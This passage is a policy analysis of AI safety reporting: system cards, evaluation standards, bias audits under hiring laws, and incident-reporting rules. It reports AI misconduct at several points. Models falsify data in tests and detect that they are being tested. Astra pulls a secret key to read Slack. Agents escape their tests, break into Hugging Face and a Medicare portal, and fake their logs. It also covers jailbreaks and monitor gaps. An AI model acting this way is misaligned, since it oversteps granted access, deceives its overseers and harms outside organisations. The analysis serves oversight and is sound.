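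Good behaviour in a test can also be hard to interpret. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning showed awareness that it was being tested. Apollo had only three days with the model and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

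OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work comes closer to normal use. The company replayed tasks from its own staff, with another AI model simulating the tools. Flags for more serious misbehaviour were rare, with 34 for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol in 54,218 tasks. In one case, Astra, assigned to investigate duplicate notifications, extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking. To check how realistic the replays were, OpenAI had a model guess which of two recordings was the original. The model chose the replay 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the replay were a perfect imitation.

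Some of the fall in flags from 73 to 34 could come from poorer detection rather than better behaviour, because OpenAI judged misbehaviour partly from the written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's did. OpenAI advises readers to consider the limits of its monitoring when interpreting the results.

Anthropic's summaries are harder to compare with these numbers. Its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases its argument on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing "very low alignment risk". Anthropic found that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and had no new concerning alignment properties. This approach sensibly avoids repeating work, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5. Anthropic's conclusion is also about the level of risk, whereas OpenAI's main figures are about change. Even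 if Astra misbehaves half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, it could be worse than Opus 5 or much better, and neither card shows which because the companies did not give both models the same tests.

### Reporting on safeguards

A model's measured refusal rate depends on who wrote the requests, even though refusals seem easier to measure than a model's aims. OpenAI gave Astra a safety score of 0.998 out of 1 on its own set of severe biological requests. SecureBio used another set and found that Astra, with safeguards on, refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI's covers only severe requests, and SecureBio has noted that the responses a model doesn't refuse to give can vary a lot in how dangerous they are. In both tests, Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol but refused slightly more harmless requests.

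OpenAI also looked for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse. Four outside companies found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, but OpenAI's automated search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI added protections against them and kept testing. Part of this search used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on graphics chips. This shows a serious effort, but readers can't use it to estimate how long a skilled attacker would need to find the next jailbreak.

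A useful safeguards section also describes gaps in the safeguards. Astra's misalignment monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause a conversation. OpenAI discloses that the monitor doesn't cover one of the company's interfaces for software developers, that on some others it can raise an alert but not stop the agent, and that harm may occur before it intervenes. The public section summarizes a longer internal Safeguards Report, which includes details that could help attackers. OpenAI's leaders based their decision to release Astra on the internal report.

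### STREAM, a standard for reporting tests

Many of these difficulties would be smaller if companies described their tests in the same way. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for one kind of test, benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard has six groups of criteria:

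- Threat relevance: which danger the test concerns, what result would confirm or rule out a worrying ability, and an example question with the model's response.
- Construction and grading: the number and type of questions, how the company scored them, and who or what did the grading.
- Elicitation: the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were on, and the methods for bringing out its abilities.
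- Model performance: average or best scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- Baseline: how people did on the test and how the company recruited them, or a reason for using a different comparison.
- Interpretation: the overall conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, predictions about future models, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreements among them.

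An outside reader can score a report against the criteria, giving 1 point for each criterion fully met, 0.5 for each partly met and 0 for each not met. For example, an invented report might describe a test this way: "Our model scored 62% on an internal test of virology knowledge. Experts scored 70%, so we consider the risk low." The table shows how this description scores on eight of the criteria.

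| Criterion | Points | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the ability and the threat | 0.5 | Names virology but not how an attacker would use it |
| States what result would be worrying | 0.5 | Implies that the expert score is the limit |
| Gives the number of questions | 0 | Missing |
| Describes the question type and scoring | 0 | Missing |
| Lists the safeguards active during the test | 0 | Missing |
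| Gives the uncertainty and number of runs | 0 | Missing |
| Describes the human sample and recruitment | 0 | "Experts" could mean three students or 40 professors |
| Gives human scores and differences from the AI test | 0.5 | Gives a score but not the conditions |

The total is 1.5 out of 8, and the missing details could reverse the conclusion. If the test had 50 questions, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 49% to 75%, so the model might be as good as the experts. With 500 questions, it would run from about 58% to 66%. If the model refused a tenth of the questions, its score could be as high as 72% without refusals. The question type matters too. Guessing would score 25% if each question had four options and one right answer, but almost nothing if each required picking every correct statement from a list of ten.

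OpenAI's description of Astra's virology test includes most of what the invented description lacks. OpenAI reports that the test had 322 questions, that a response got credit only if it selected every true statement and no false ones, and that 36 virologists averaged 22.1%. But the descriptions of the two open-ended tests leave out who or what graded the answers. This omission matters more than it would for a multiple-choice test, because a lenient grader could raise the score.

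Reports from spring 2025 had similar gaps. McCaslin and colleagues found that model reports frequently left out basic details of method, and they gave two examples. For its o3 report, OpenAI changed a public set of questions about laboratory protocols from multiple choice to open-ended. This made the test harder and more realistic, but outsiders can't interpret the scores unless the company documents such changes well. In the Claude 4 report, Anthropic described a controlled trial of whether AI helps people acquire biological weapons and make plans involving them. The trial could be very informative, but less so if outsiders can't examine how Anthropic ran it.

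Companies omit some details deliberately, because a detailed example question about pathogens could help an attacker. In these cases, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the company show the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. They also stress that STREAM rates the reporting rather than the quality of the test. A company could therefore get full marks for clearly describing a test that measures the wrong thing.

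### Complete cards and rigorous tests

Outside the frontier companies, model reports often omit information entirely. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face. Over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. Around 65% mentioned safety evaluation and 60% bias and fairness, often superficially, and only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how the model arrives at its outputs. The paper describes several safety-critical categories as below 50%, but gives a figure that low only for interpretability.

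The cards also had no common structure. The researchers counted 947 different section names, and information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. A regulator comparing a hundred cards would first have to work out which sections matched. Mamirov and colleagues propose reporting 20 to 30 core fields for every high-impact model, in a format that software can read.

They then built a system that searches for public documents about a model and has three language models vote on whether each topic is covered in detail, only mentioned or absent. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. Safety evaluation and critical risks make up 45% of the total score, so long technical sections can't make up for missing safety information. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored around 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The models lost the most points on deceptive behaviour, which was worth 4 points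 per model. Together they lost 148 of the 200 points available.

A low score of this kind is good evidence that something is missing or hard to find, but a high score is much weaker evidence of safety, because it measures whether a company wrote about a topic in detail. A company that tried 12 well-known jailbreaks and described each one could score as high as a company that spent months looking for new ones. Credit for detail can also differ widely from a reader's judgement of the content, as it did for Gemini 3. Mamirov and colleagues credit Google's card with detailed sections on safety evaluations, while thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, called Google's account for Gemini 3 Pro a brief overview that often mentioned a test without giving the result. He much preferred Anthropic's 150-page card for Opus 4.5, though he found a few withheld results there too.

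Even a thorough card can have weak methods. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, praises Anthropic's card as thorough and honest about its limits but raises three objections. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning miss any reasoning it doesn't write down. Anthropic probably underestimated how often the model detected that it was being tested. And most of the AI evaluators came from the same family as the model under test, so they may have agreed because they shared blind spots. The post concludes that some of the card's verdicts are stated more confidently than the methods justify, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

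These objections apply to OpenAI as well. AISI estimated that, without writing down any reasoning, Astra can solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, up from under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also used its own models to judge Astra's reasoning and the realism of its simulations. OpenAI would get credit for disclosing this under a STREAM-style checklist, but someone would still need to repeat the judging with people or another company's model to remove the weakness.

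### Models in use inside the company

A report published at release comes too late if the company's staff have already used the model for months, and a company may never release some of its models. Models used internally can be especially risky because of the work they do. Anthropic already recognises in its framework that they could interfere with their successors' training or with the evidence about their safety. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) adds that a misaligned or compromised model could insert exploitable flaws into code. Anthropic used its Mythos model widely within the company before release, and staff reported that an early version made them four times as productive on average.

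Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed if it does privileged work for its developer, such as AI research, training-data generation or safety testing, even if customers can use it too. Other researchers count only models that nobody but the developer can use. The broader definition is better for reporting because, under the narrower one, Astra would have stopped counting as internally deployed on the day of its release, even though the release did not require any change in its access to OpenAI's systems.

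They propose disclosures in four categories, including the following:

| Category | Questions for the developer |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How does the model relate to public models, and how does it score on tests of AI research? What share of the company's computing for running models goes to internal ones? |
| Usage | What tasks does it do? Does it run without human direction for minutes, hours or days? What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review? |
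| Safety mitigations | What monitoring is in place, and has anyone tried to make the model fool it? |
| Governance | Which uses does the company forbid? Roughly how many employees have access? What happens if the model behaves worryingly? |

OpenAI answers some of these questions in Astra's card. It says it encrypts the model, monitors all internal work in which Astra uses tools, alerts staff who can stop that work, and required Astra to pass alignment tests before its wider internal use. The card also has extensive results on whether Astra can fool monitors. But the section on internal deployment leaves out how many employees have access, how long Astra runs without direction and how much of its work a person checks, so readers learn little about how much depends on these protections.

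Companies have reasons to withhold some information. Figures on computing could reveal a new training run to competitors or push them to automate their own research faster, and details of monitoring could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade it. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries, delaying sensitive facts and giving the rest to regulators or trusted outsiders. They admit that a company's reputation could still suffer if its practices turn out to be worrying. Summaries can also easily be too general to be useful. For example, "Our models help with coding" could describe either a company whose staff check every line or one whose agents rewrite the training software overnight.

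The confidential summaries that large developers send to Cal OES could contain more, but Charnock and colleagues point out that SB 53 doesn't specify what information about internal deployments they should include. Measure 7.1 of the EU code does cover a model's use in developing and evaluating other models, but the report is due only when the company puts the model on the market.

Quarterly filing also delays disclosure. Under New York's current guidance, if a model starts internal work in early January 2027, the summary for that quarter isn't due until the end of April. By then the model could have spent nearly four months helping to build its successor. For test scores, Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting after each major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Regulators could apply the same rule to the whole summary, so that a major update would trigger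 a report straight away.

Anthropic's public Risk Reports are the closest existing substitute. Anthropic publishes system cards with each release, but expects to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It intends these reports to go beyond the cards' analysis of what its models can do. For an earlier report on the risk of sabotage, it also gave METR internal documents and answered METR's questions. Reviewers with this kind of access can find things the company doesn't know. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

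## Reports on bias and discrimination

Whether an AI system is biased depends largely on how people use it. A language model that corrects spelling doesn't decide who gets a job, but if an employer uses the same model to rank applicants, it may rank women too low. The people affected belong to identifiable groups, and many of them go through the same process, so an auditor can measure bias by counting how many from each group succeed, a method that doesn't work for AI-assisted pandemics.

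An employer or bank that uses AI to make decisions usually holds the data about those decisions, so laws on bias place many of the reporting duties on the organisations that use AI. The developer of the underlying model may never see the results.

### The impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 is the most developed law requiring audits of AI, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). Since July 2023, employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates in the city have had to get an independent audit of it every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

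The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scored above the median.

Suppose an invented employer, Cedar, uses a tool to screen applicants for two jobs.

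| Job | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 120 of 200 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Analyst | 80 of 200 (40%) | 24 of 100 (24%) | 0.60 |
| Both jobs | 200 of 400 (50%) | 84 of 200 (42%) | 0.84 |

Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb from US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a tool has an adverse impact on the group. The difference should also be unlikely to be due to chance. For the analysts, the overall selection rate is 104 out of 300, or 0.347, so the standard error is √(0.347 × 0.653 × (1/200 + 1/100)) = 0.0583. The gap of 0.16 is about 2.7 times the standard error, above the usual cutoff of 1.96.

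Cedar's tool therefore appears to have an adverse impact on Black applicants for analyst jobs, but the combined ratio of 0.84 does not show it. Local Law 144 allows Cedar's auditor to combine data from different jobs and from other employers that use the same tool.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in about 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers, all of which used screening algorithms from the company pymetrics. Overall, the algorithms recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When the researchers analysed each position separately, 10.62% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. The analysis covers only applicants who stated their race, and most did not.

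Looking only at who gets hired can also hide disparities. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined a public employment agency in Barcelona, where women made up 51.5% of registrants and 49.8% of those hired. That difference was not statistically significant, but an audit of the whole process found five disparities, including an impact ratio of 0.786 in shortlisting for mid-salary jobs. The paper argues that such gaps are the rule in AI-assisted decisions, but evidence from one agency can't establish that.

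Local Law 144 does not set a minimum ratio. Employers do not have to act on an audit's results, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, so Cedar could publish the ratio of 0.60 and keep using the tool. But the published figure could help a rejected applicant sue. In December 2025 New York State expressly recognised claims based on a practice's discriminatory effect, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. By contrast, a federal executive order of April 2025 told agencies to make such cases a low priority.

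### What New York's audits contain

Employers largely decide for themselves whether Local Law 144 applies to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other factors such as human judgement. An employer that gives the tool and an interview equal weight could therefore conclude that it doesn't need an audit.

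*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* reports that only 19 audits appeared in the law's first six months. According to *Applied and Filtered*, Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that only 5% had posted an audit. They called this "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell whether an employer without an audit is breaking the law or isn't covered by it. Employers with embarrassing results have a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them, so the published audits may show better results than the unpublished ones.

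For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding and analysing 116 audits from the law's first 16 months. They found that 53% of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8, and that all of the low ratios involved race, or race and sex together. This is compatible with the earlier finding by Wright and colleagues that 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8. Those 386 ratios came from only 13 reports, about 30 in each, so a report could easily contain one low ratio even if nearly all of its others were high.

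Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Suppose 50 more people applied to Cedar without stating their race. If all of them were Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 84 out of 250, and the combined ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.67. If the tool selected them all instead, Black applicants would have the highest selection rate. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. If these applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, 28% of the ratios could be below 0.8.

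Some audits had more basic faults. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate. At least one audit used randomly generated scores in place of real ones. Some employers or auditors also replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so readers could no longer compare the two. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive where employers must file their audits and can't overwrite them.

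The city's enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached the department.

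The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including demonstrations of the tools where appropriate and better handling of complaints. It now has more money and staff, and algorithmic decisions are an early focus, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026). Better enforcement could expose missing or faulty audits, but Cedar could still lawfully publish only its combined ratio.

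### Impact assessments in Europe

The EU AI Act deals with bias mainly through its rules on "high-risk" systems, which include tools for recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. These rules depend on what a system is for, so they apply even to models far below the compute threshold for systemic risk. A system's supplier must examine the training data for possible biases, document how the system works and register it in an EU database.

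Under Article 27, some of the organisations that use high-risk systems must also carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before they start. They have to describe:

- how, for how long and how often they will use the system;
- which groups of people it could affect, and the specific harms it could cause them;
- how people will oversee it;
- what they will do if the harms occur, including how they will handle complaints.

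Organizations covered by Article 27 then send the results of their assessment to a national regulator. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A bank's loan-scoring system and Cedar's recruitment tool are both high-risk, but only the bank would have to assess its system. Article 27 doesn't require an impact ratio or any other particular statistic. The public will see a summary only if a public authority uses the system, and not always then.

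The EU's rules for high-risk AI are not binding yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU's Omnibus law, in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a broader method, HUDERIA, for assessing a system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has four parts. An organisation first analyses the context to decide whether a system needs a full assessment, and consults the people the system could affect. It then assesses how serious, widespread, reversible and likely the harms are, and plans how to prevent or remedy them. The organisation repeats the process as the system or its setting changes. HUDERIA is voluntary guidance, but it could fill a gap in an audit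 like Cedar's. For example, Local Law 144 doesn't require auditors to examine disability, but a HUDERIA consultation might reveal that disabled applicants can't complete the screening test.

### Colorado's retreat from impact assessments

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the new version drops the original law's annual impact assessments and its general duty to take reasonable care.

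The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) instead focuses on informing individuals. It covers decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. An organisation must tell people in advance that an automated tool will influence such a decision. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain it and the tool's role in it. That person can also correct false data and request a human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

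A rejected applicant will therefore learn that a tool influenced her rejection, but the employer won't have to tell her or the state whether the tool rejects women more often than men. Even an accurate explanation of her own case wouldn't show her such a disparity. An impact ratio can reveal it but doesn't explain individual decisions.

The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. In May 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by xAI could delay it. By October, the state's attorney general had issued draft rules to implement the law, according to National Law Review's *US Employers Face Evolving State Obligations for Human Resources AI*. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, companies will usually have 60 days to correct a violation before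 facing enforcement, if the attorney general thinks it can be corrected. Applicants can still sue under the state's existing discrimination laws.

### Bias scores in model reports

Frontier developers test for bias by asking a model standard questions and counting how often its answers reflect a stereotype. A common question set is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which Alicia Parrish and colleagues released in 2021. The 2025 system cards for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 include BBQ results. BBQ is also the only bias test named in the scoring system of Mamirov and colleagues, which gives bias and fairness 3 points out of 100, and CBRN and cyber risk 5 each.

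BBQ questions come in an ambiguous version and a clear version. For example, a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old take a computer test, and the model has to say who struggled. In the ambiguous version, the right answer is that nobody can tell. The clear version adds that the 25-year-old couldn't open the file.

Suppose a model gets 1,000 ambiguous questions. It correctly answers that nobody can tell in 950, picks the stereotyped person in 40 and picks the other person in 10. Its accuracy is 95%, and 80% of its wrong answers follow the stereotype. The bias score is (1 − 0.95) × (2 × 0.80 − 1) = 0.03, or 3%, on a scale from −100% to 100%. A score of zero can mean that the model never guessed, or that its guesses were split evenly between the two people. A model that says nobody can tell even when the question is clear would also score zero, so readers need its accuracy on the clear questions too.

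A low BBQ score is weak evidence of fairness in hiring or lending because selection can magnify small differences. For example, a model might mark job applications out of 100, with women averaging 1.5 points less than men and both groups' marks following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. If the employer interviews everyone above the men's average, 50% of men and 44% of women get interviews, an impact ratio of 0.88. If the cutoff admits only the top 5% of men, about 3.6% of women pass and the ratio falls to 0.73. The developer can't calculate this ratio in advance because the employer chooses the cutoff.

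Some tests come closer to real decisions. In 2023 Anthropic published a set of hypothetical cases, such as loan applications, that vary only details such as the person's age, sex and race. OpenAI reported results from this kind of test for its o1 model. These tests can catch a model that treats otherwise identical people differently, but real applicants differ in other ways too. A lending model that isn't given an applicant's race might still give lower scores to people from certain neighbourhoods. pymetrics scored applicants on how they played online games, without using their race, and tried to remove bias from each model, but Bommasani and colleagues still found adverse impact.

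### Should frontier safety reports cover bias?

The best argument for leaving bias out of safety reports is that developers often don't have the evidence that matters. OpenAI can't know how many women a particular employer rejects, and that employer might skip its own checks after seeing a good benchmark score in a system card. Audits already give this kind of false reassurance. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that claimed its bias audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. Separate reports can also be more precise, because bias and extreme risks need different evidence.

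Often there is no separate report on bias. In New York most employers publish nothing, Colorado has dropped its annual assessments, and the EU's duties don't take effect for another year. Readers of a frontier report may then mistake the lack of reporting on bias for a sign that it is a minor issue.

Individual employers also can't see harms that arise when many of them use the same algorithms. Among applicants to ten positions that used pymetrics, 4% were recommended for none of them, more than chance would predict. An employer with excellent impact ratios could still be contributing to this problem, which a supplier that serves many employers is better placed to notice.

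The AI Act gives some support for including bias. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) note that one of the Act's recitals, which explain the binding text, links systemic risk to harmful bias as well as CBRN weapons. They asked 76 experts which measures would reduce four such risks, including bias and CBRN. For each risk, at least 62% agreed that outside audits before release would help, and at least 70% agreed that incident reporting would. However, they told the experts to assume that the measures were compulsory and competently enforced, which was not true of New York's audits.

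A short section on bias in each system card would be a reasonable compromise. The developer could report tests that resemble real decisions, state which uses it forbids or hasn't tested, and explain what a customer must measure before using the model to judge people. Employers and lenders would still have to report their own selection rates for each type of decision. The Future of Life Institute already grades companies on current harms and existential safety separately in its index, so it is possible to cover both without combining them into one score.

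## Incident reports: what must be told after something goes wrong

Incident reports describe something that has already gone wrong, whereas safety frameworks and model reports mostly cover harm that might happen. Governments ask for incident reports because the developer usually knows most about a failure and has reasons to keep quiet about it. In 2026, AI agents repeatedly got out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems, and it was often unclear whether the developer had to report these incidents.

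### The parts of an incident rule

An incident rule must specify what counts as an incident, when the reporting period starts, how long it lasts, what the report must contain, who receives it, and what the public will see. Suppose that in March 2027 an agent built on a model from Alder, the invented large developer, deletes a hospital's medication records, and a patient falls ill after getting the wrong dose. The hospital notices on 1 March, but Alder doesn't learn until 10 March that its model was responsible.

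Under the EU code, the reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, which for Alder is 10 March. If the records are permanently lost, the incident may count as a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, which would make the first report due on 12 March. If the hospital has a backup, the deadline is instead based on the patient's illness and falls on 25 March. California's deadline would also be 25 March, provided that the event counts as a loss of control that injured someone. New York's deadline would be 13 March.

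| | EU code, Commitment 9 | AI Act, Article 73 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | Critical safety incident | Same definition as California |
| Clock starts | Company becomes aware of its model's involvement | Supplier becomes aware of the incident | Developer discovers the incident | Developer knows of the incident |
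| Deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm; updates every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | 2 days for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Contents | Timeline, harm, people affected, chain of events, the model's role, corrective steps, root cause | Set out in a draft Commission template | Date, reasons the incident qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | Little more than a date and a summary |
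| Recipient | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | National authorities | Cal OES; a suitable authority, such as the police, for the 24-hour notice | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Published | Nothing routinely | Nothing routinely | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |

The EU code is the only one of the four that requires regular updates. If a company doesn't know everything by the first deadline, the code lets it record what it doesn't yet know. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report.

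California's definition is much narrower. The law firm O’Melveny lists its four categories:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.

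The first three require actual harm. The California Assembly analysis records that legislators narrowed some of the categories this way while the bill was under discussion.

California also asks for very little detail. The law, as published on the legal website Counsel Stack, requires only "a short and plain statement" of what happened. Arnold and Llerena point out that such a statement could leave open how hard it was for the agents to escape, whether the instructions pushed them towards it, how long the company took to notice, and whether it had seen anything similar before. A developer may amend its report when it learns more, but doesn't have to.

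Bias can be a reportable incident in the EU, because the AI Act's definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, includes breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the Commission's draft limits these breaches to significant interference on a large scale and gives discriminatory recruitment tools as an example. Cedar's one analyst job would probably be too small to qualify, but a supplier whose tool produced the same result at a hundred employers might have to report it. The reporting deadline is hard to apply to bias, because discrimination may have no obvious date and nobody may be aware of it until someone calculates the impact ratio. Article 73 also has little to apply to before December 2027, when the postponed rules for high-risk systems start.

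China's binding duties mostly concern content. According to the Future of Life Institute, providers must report unlawful material and users' misuse to the authorities. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes separate guidelines for emergencies involving generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and cover cyberattacks and tampering with models.

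### The attack on Hugging Face

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so only California's fourth category could apply. Arnold and Llerena break that category into three conditions and find each of them uncertain.

One requirement is that the model used deception against its developer. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, but they may have been using every available means to solve the task rather than trying to deceive OpenAI. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. METR later found that the agents had faked parts of their logs, which makes deception more plausible.

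The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to produce it. This condition is arguably met, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, not whether they would attack a real company.

Finally, the incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, because a break-in that injured nobody falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. They conclude that the law arguably did not require a report, and the Californian official who spoke to legislators took the same view. Arnold and Llerena object that nobody can judge deception or increased risk without the details that a report is supposed to provide.

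Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers such a case. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that it probably does not, because Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. TNW notes that, according to OpenAI, the model mainly responsible was internal and never released. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the attack had to be reported but that future incidents may not have to be. The question was still open in October, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

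Küsters' argument is stronger for the unreleased model than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part and was already available to the public. Article 2(8) also doesn't exempt "testing in real-world conditions", a phrase the Act uses for planned trials outside a laboratory. The agents did reach the real world, but OpenAI had planned to keep them contained.

Even if the Act covers the attack, it may not have been a "serious incident". The Act's definition lists death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights, but doesn't mention cyberattacks. The code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach". A signatory such as OpenAI would find it hard to argue that an attack on a major AI platform isn't such a breach, but a company that hasn't signed the code could rely on the Act's shorter list.

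Officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, had both informed the Commission before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI also filed a formal report on Hugging Face, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

The public got less information. On 25 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, was still asking OpenAI to release the details of the attack so that others could study it, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. Although Hugging Face was the victim, none of the four rules in the table entitled it to see a report.

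### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later.

The table shows when reports on both cases would have been due if each had met the definitions. It assumes that OpenAI knew about its role in the Hugging Face attack by 21 July, when it said so publicly. New York's law was not yet in force, so the dates under it are hypothetical.

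| Rule | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| EU code (5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach) | 26 July | Between 6 August and 5 September |
| SB 53 (15 days) | 5 August | Between 16 August and 15 September |
| RAISE Act (72 hours) | 24 July | Between 4 August and 3 September |
| Article 73 | None, since the agents were not high-risk systems | None, for the same reason |

The Medicare case fits California's definition even less well than the Hugging Face case does. Access to a portal isn't a bodily injury, and the case would fall into the fourth category only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI and the incident had shown a materially higher catastrophic risk.

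Under the EU code, whether OpenAI had to report the incident depends on whether the breach was serious. If the agent only opened a page it shouldn't have reached, OpenAI could reasonably say it didn't have to report it. If the agent copied patients' records, that position would be hard to defend. The case for reporting the incident as a violation of fundamental rights is weaker, because it requires a breach of EU law and the patients were presumably Australian. If the agent was taking part in a test of an unreleased model, the argument about Article 2(8) applies again.

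Even a report filed on time would have gone to Brussels or Sacramento. None of the four rules requires a developer to tell a foreign government that an agent has entered that government's systems. Australia's data breach law places the duty to notify on the organisation that holds the data, which can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. It would help to add a simple rule that a developer must tell a system's owner within a few days of discovering that its model entered the system without permission, regardless of the country or the amount of damage.

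### Incidents that outsiders found

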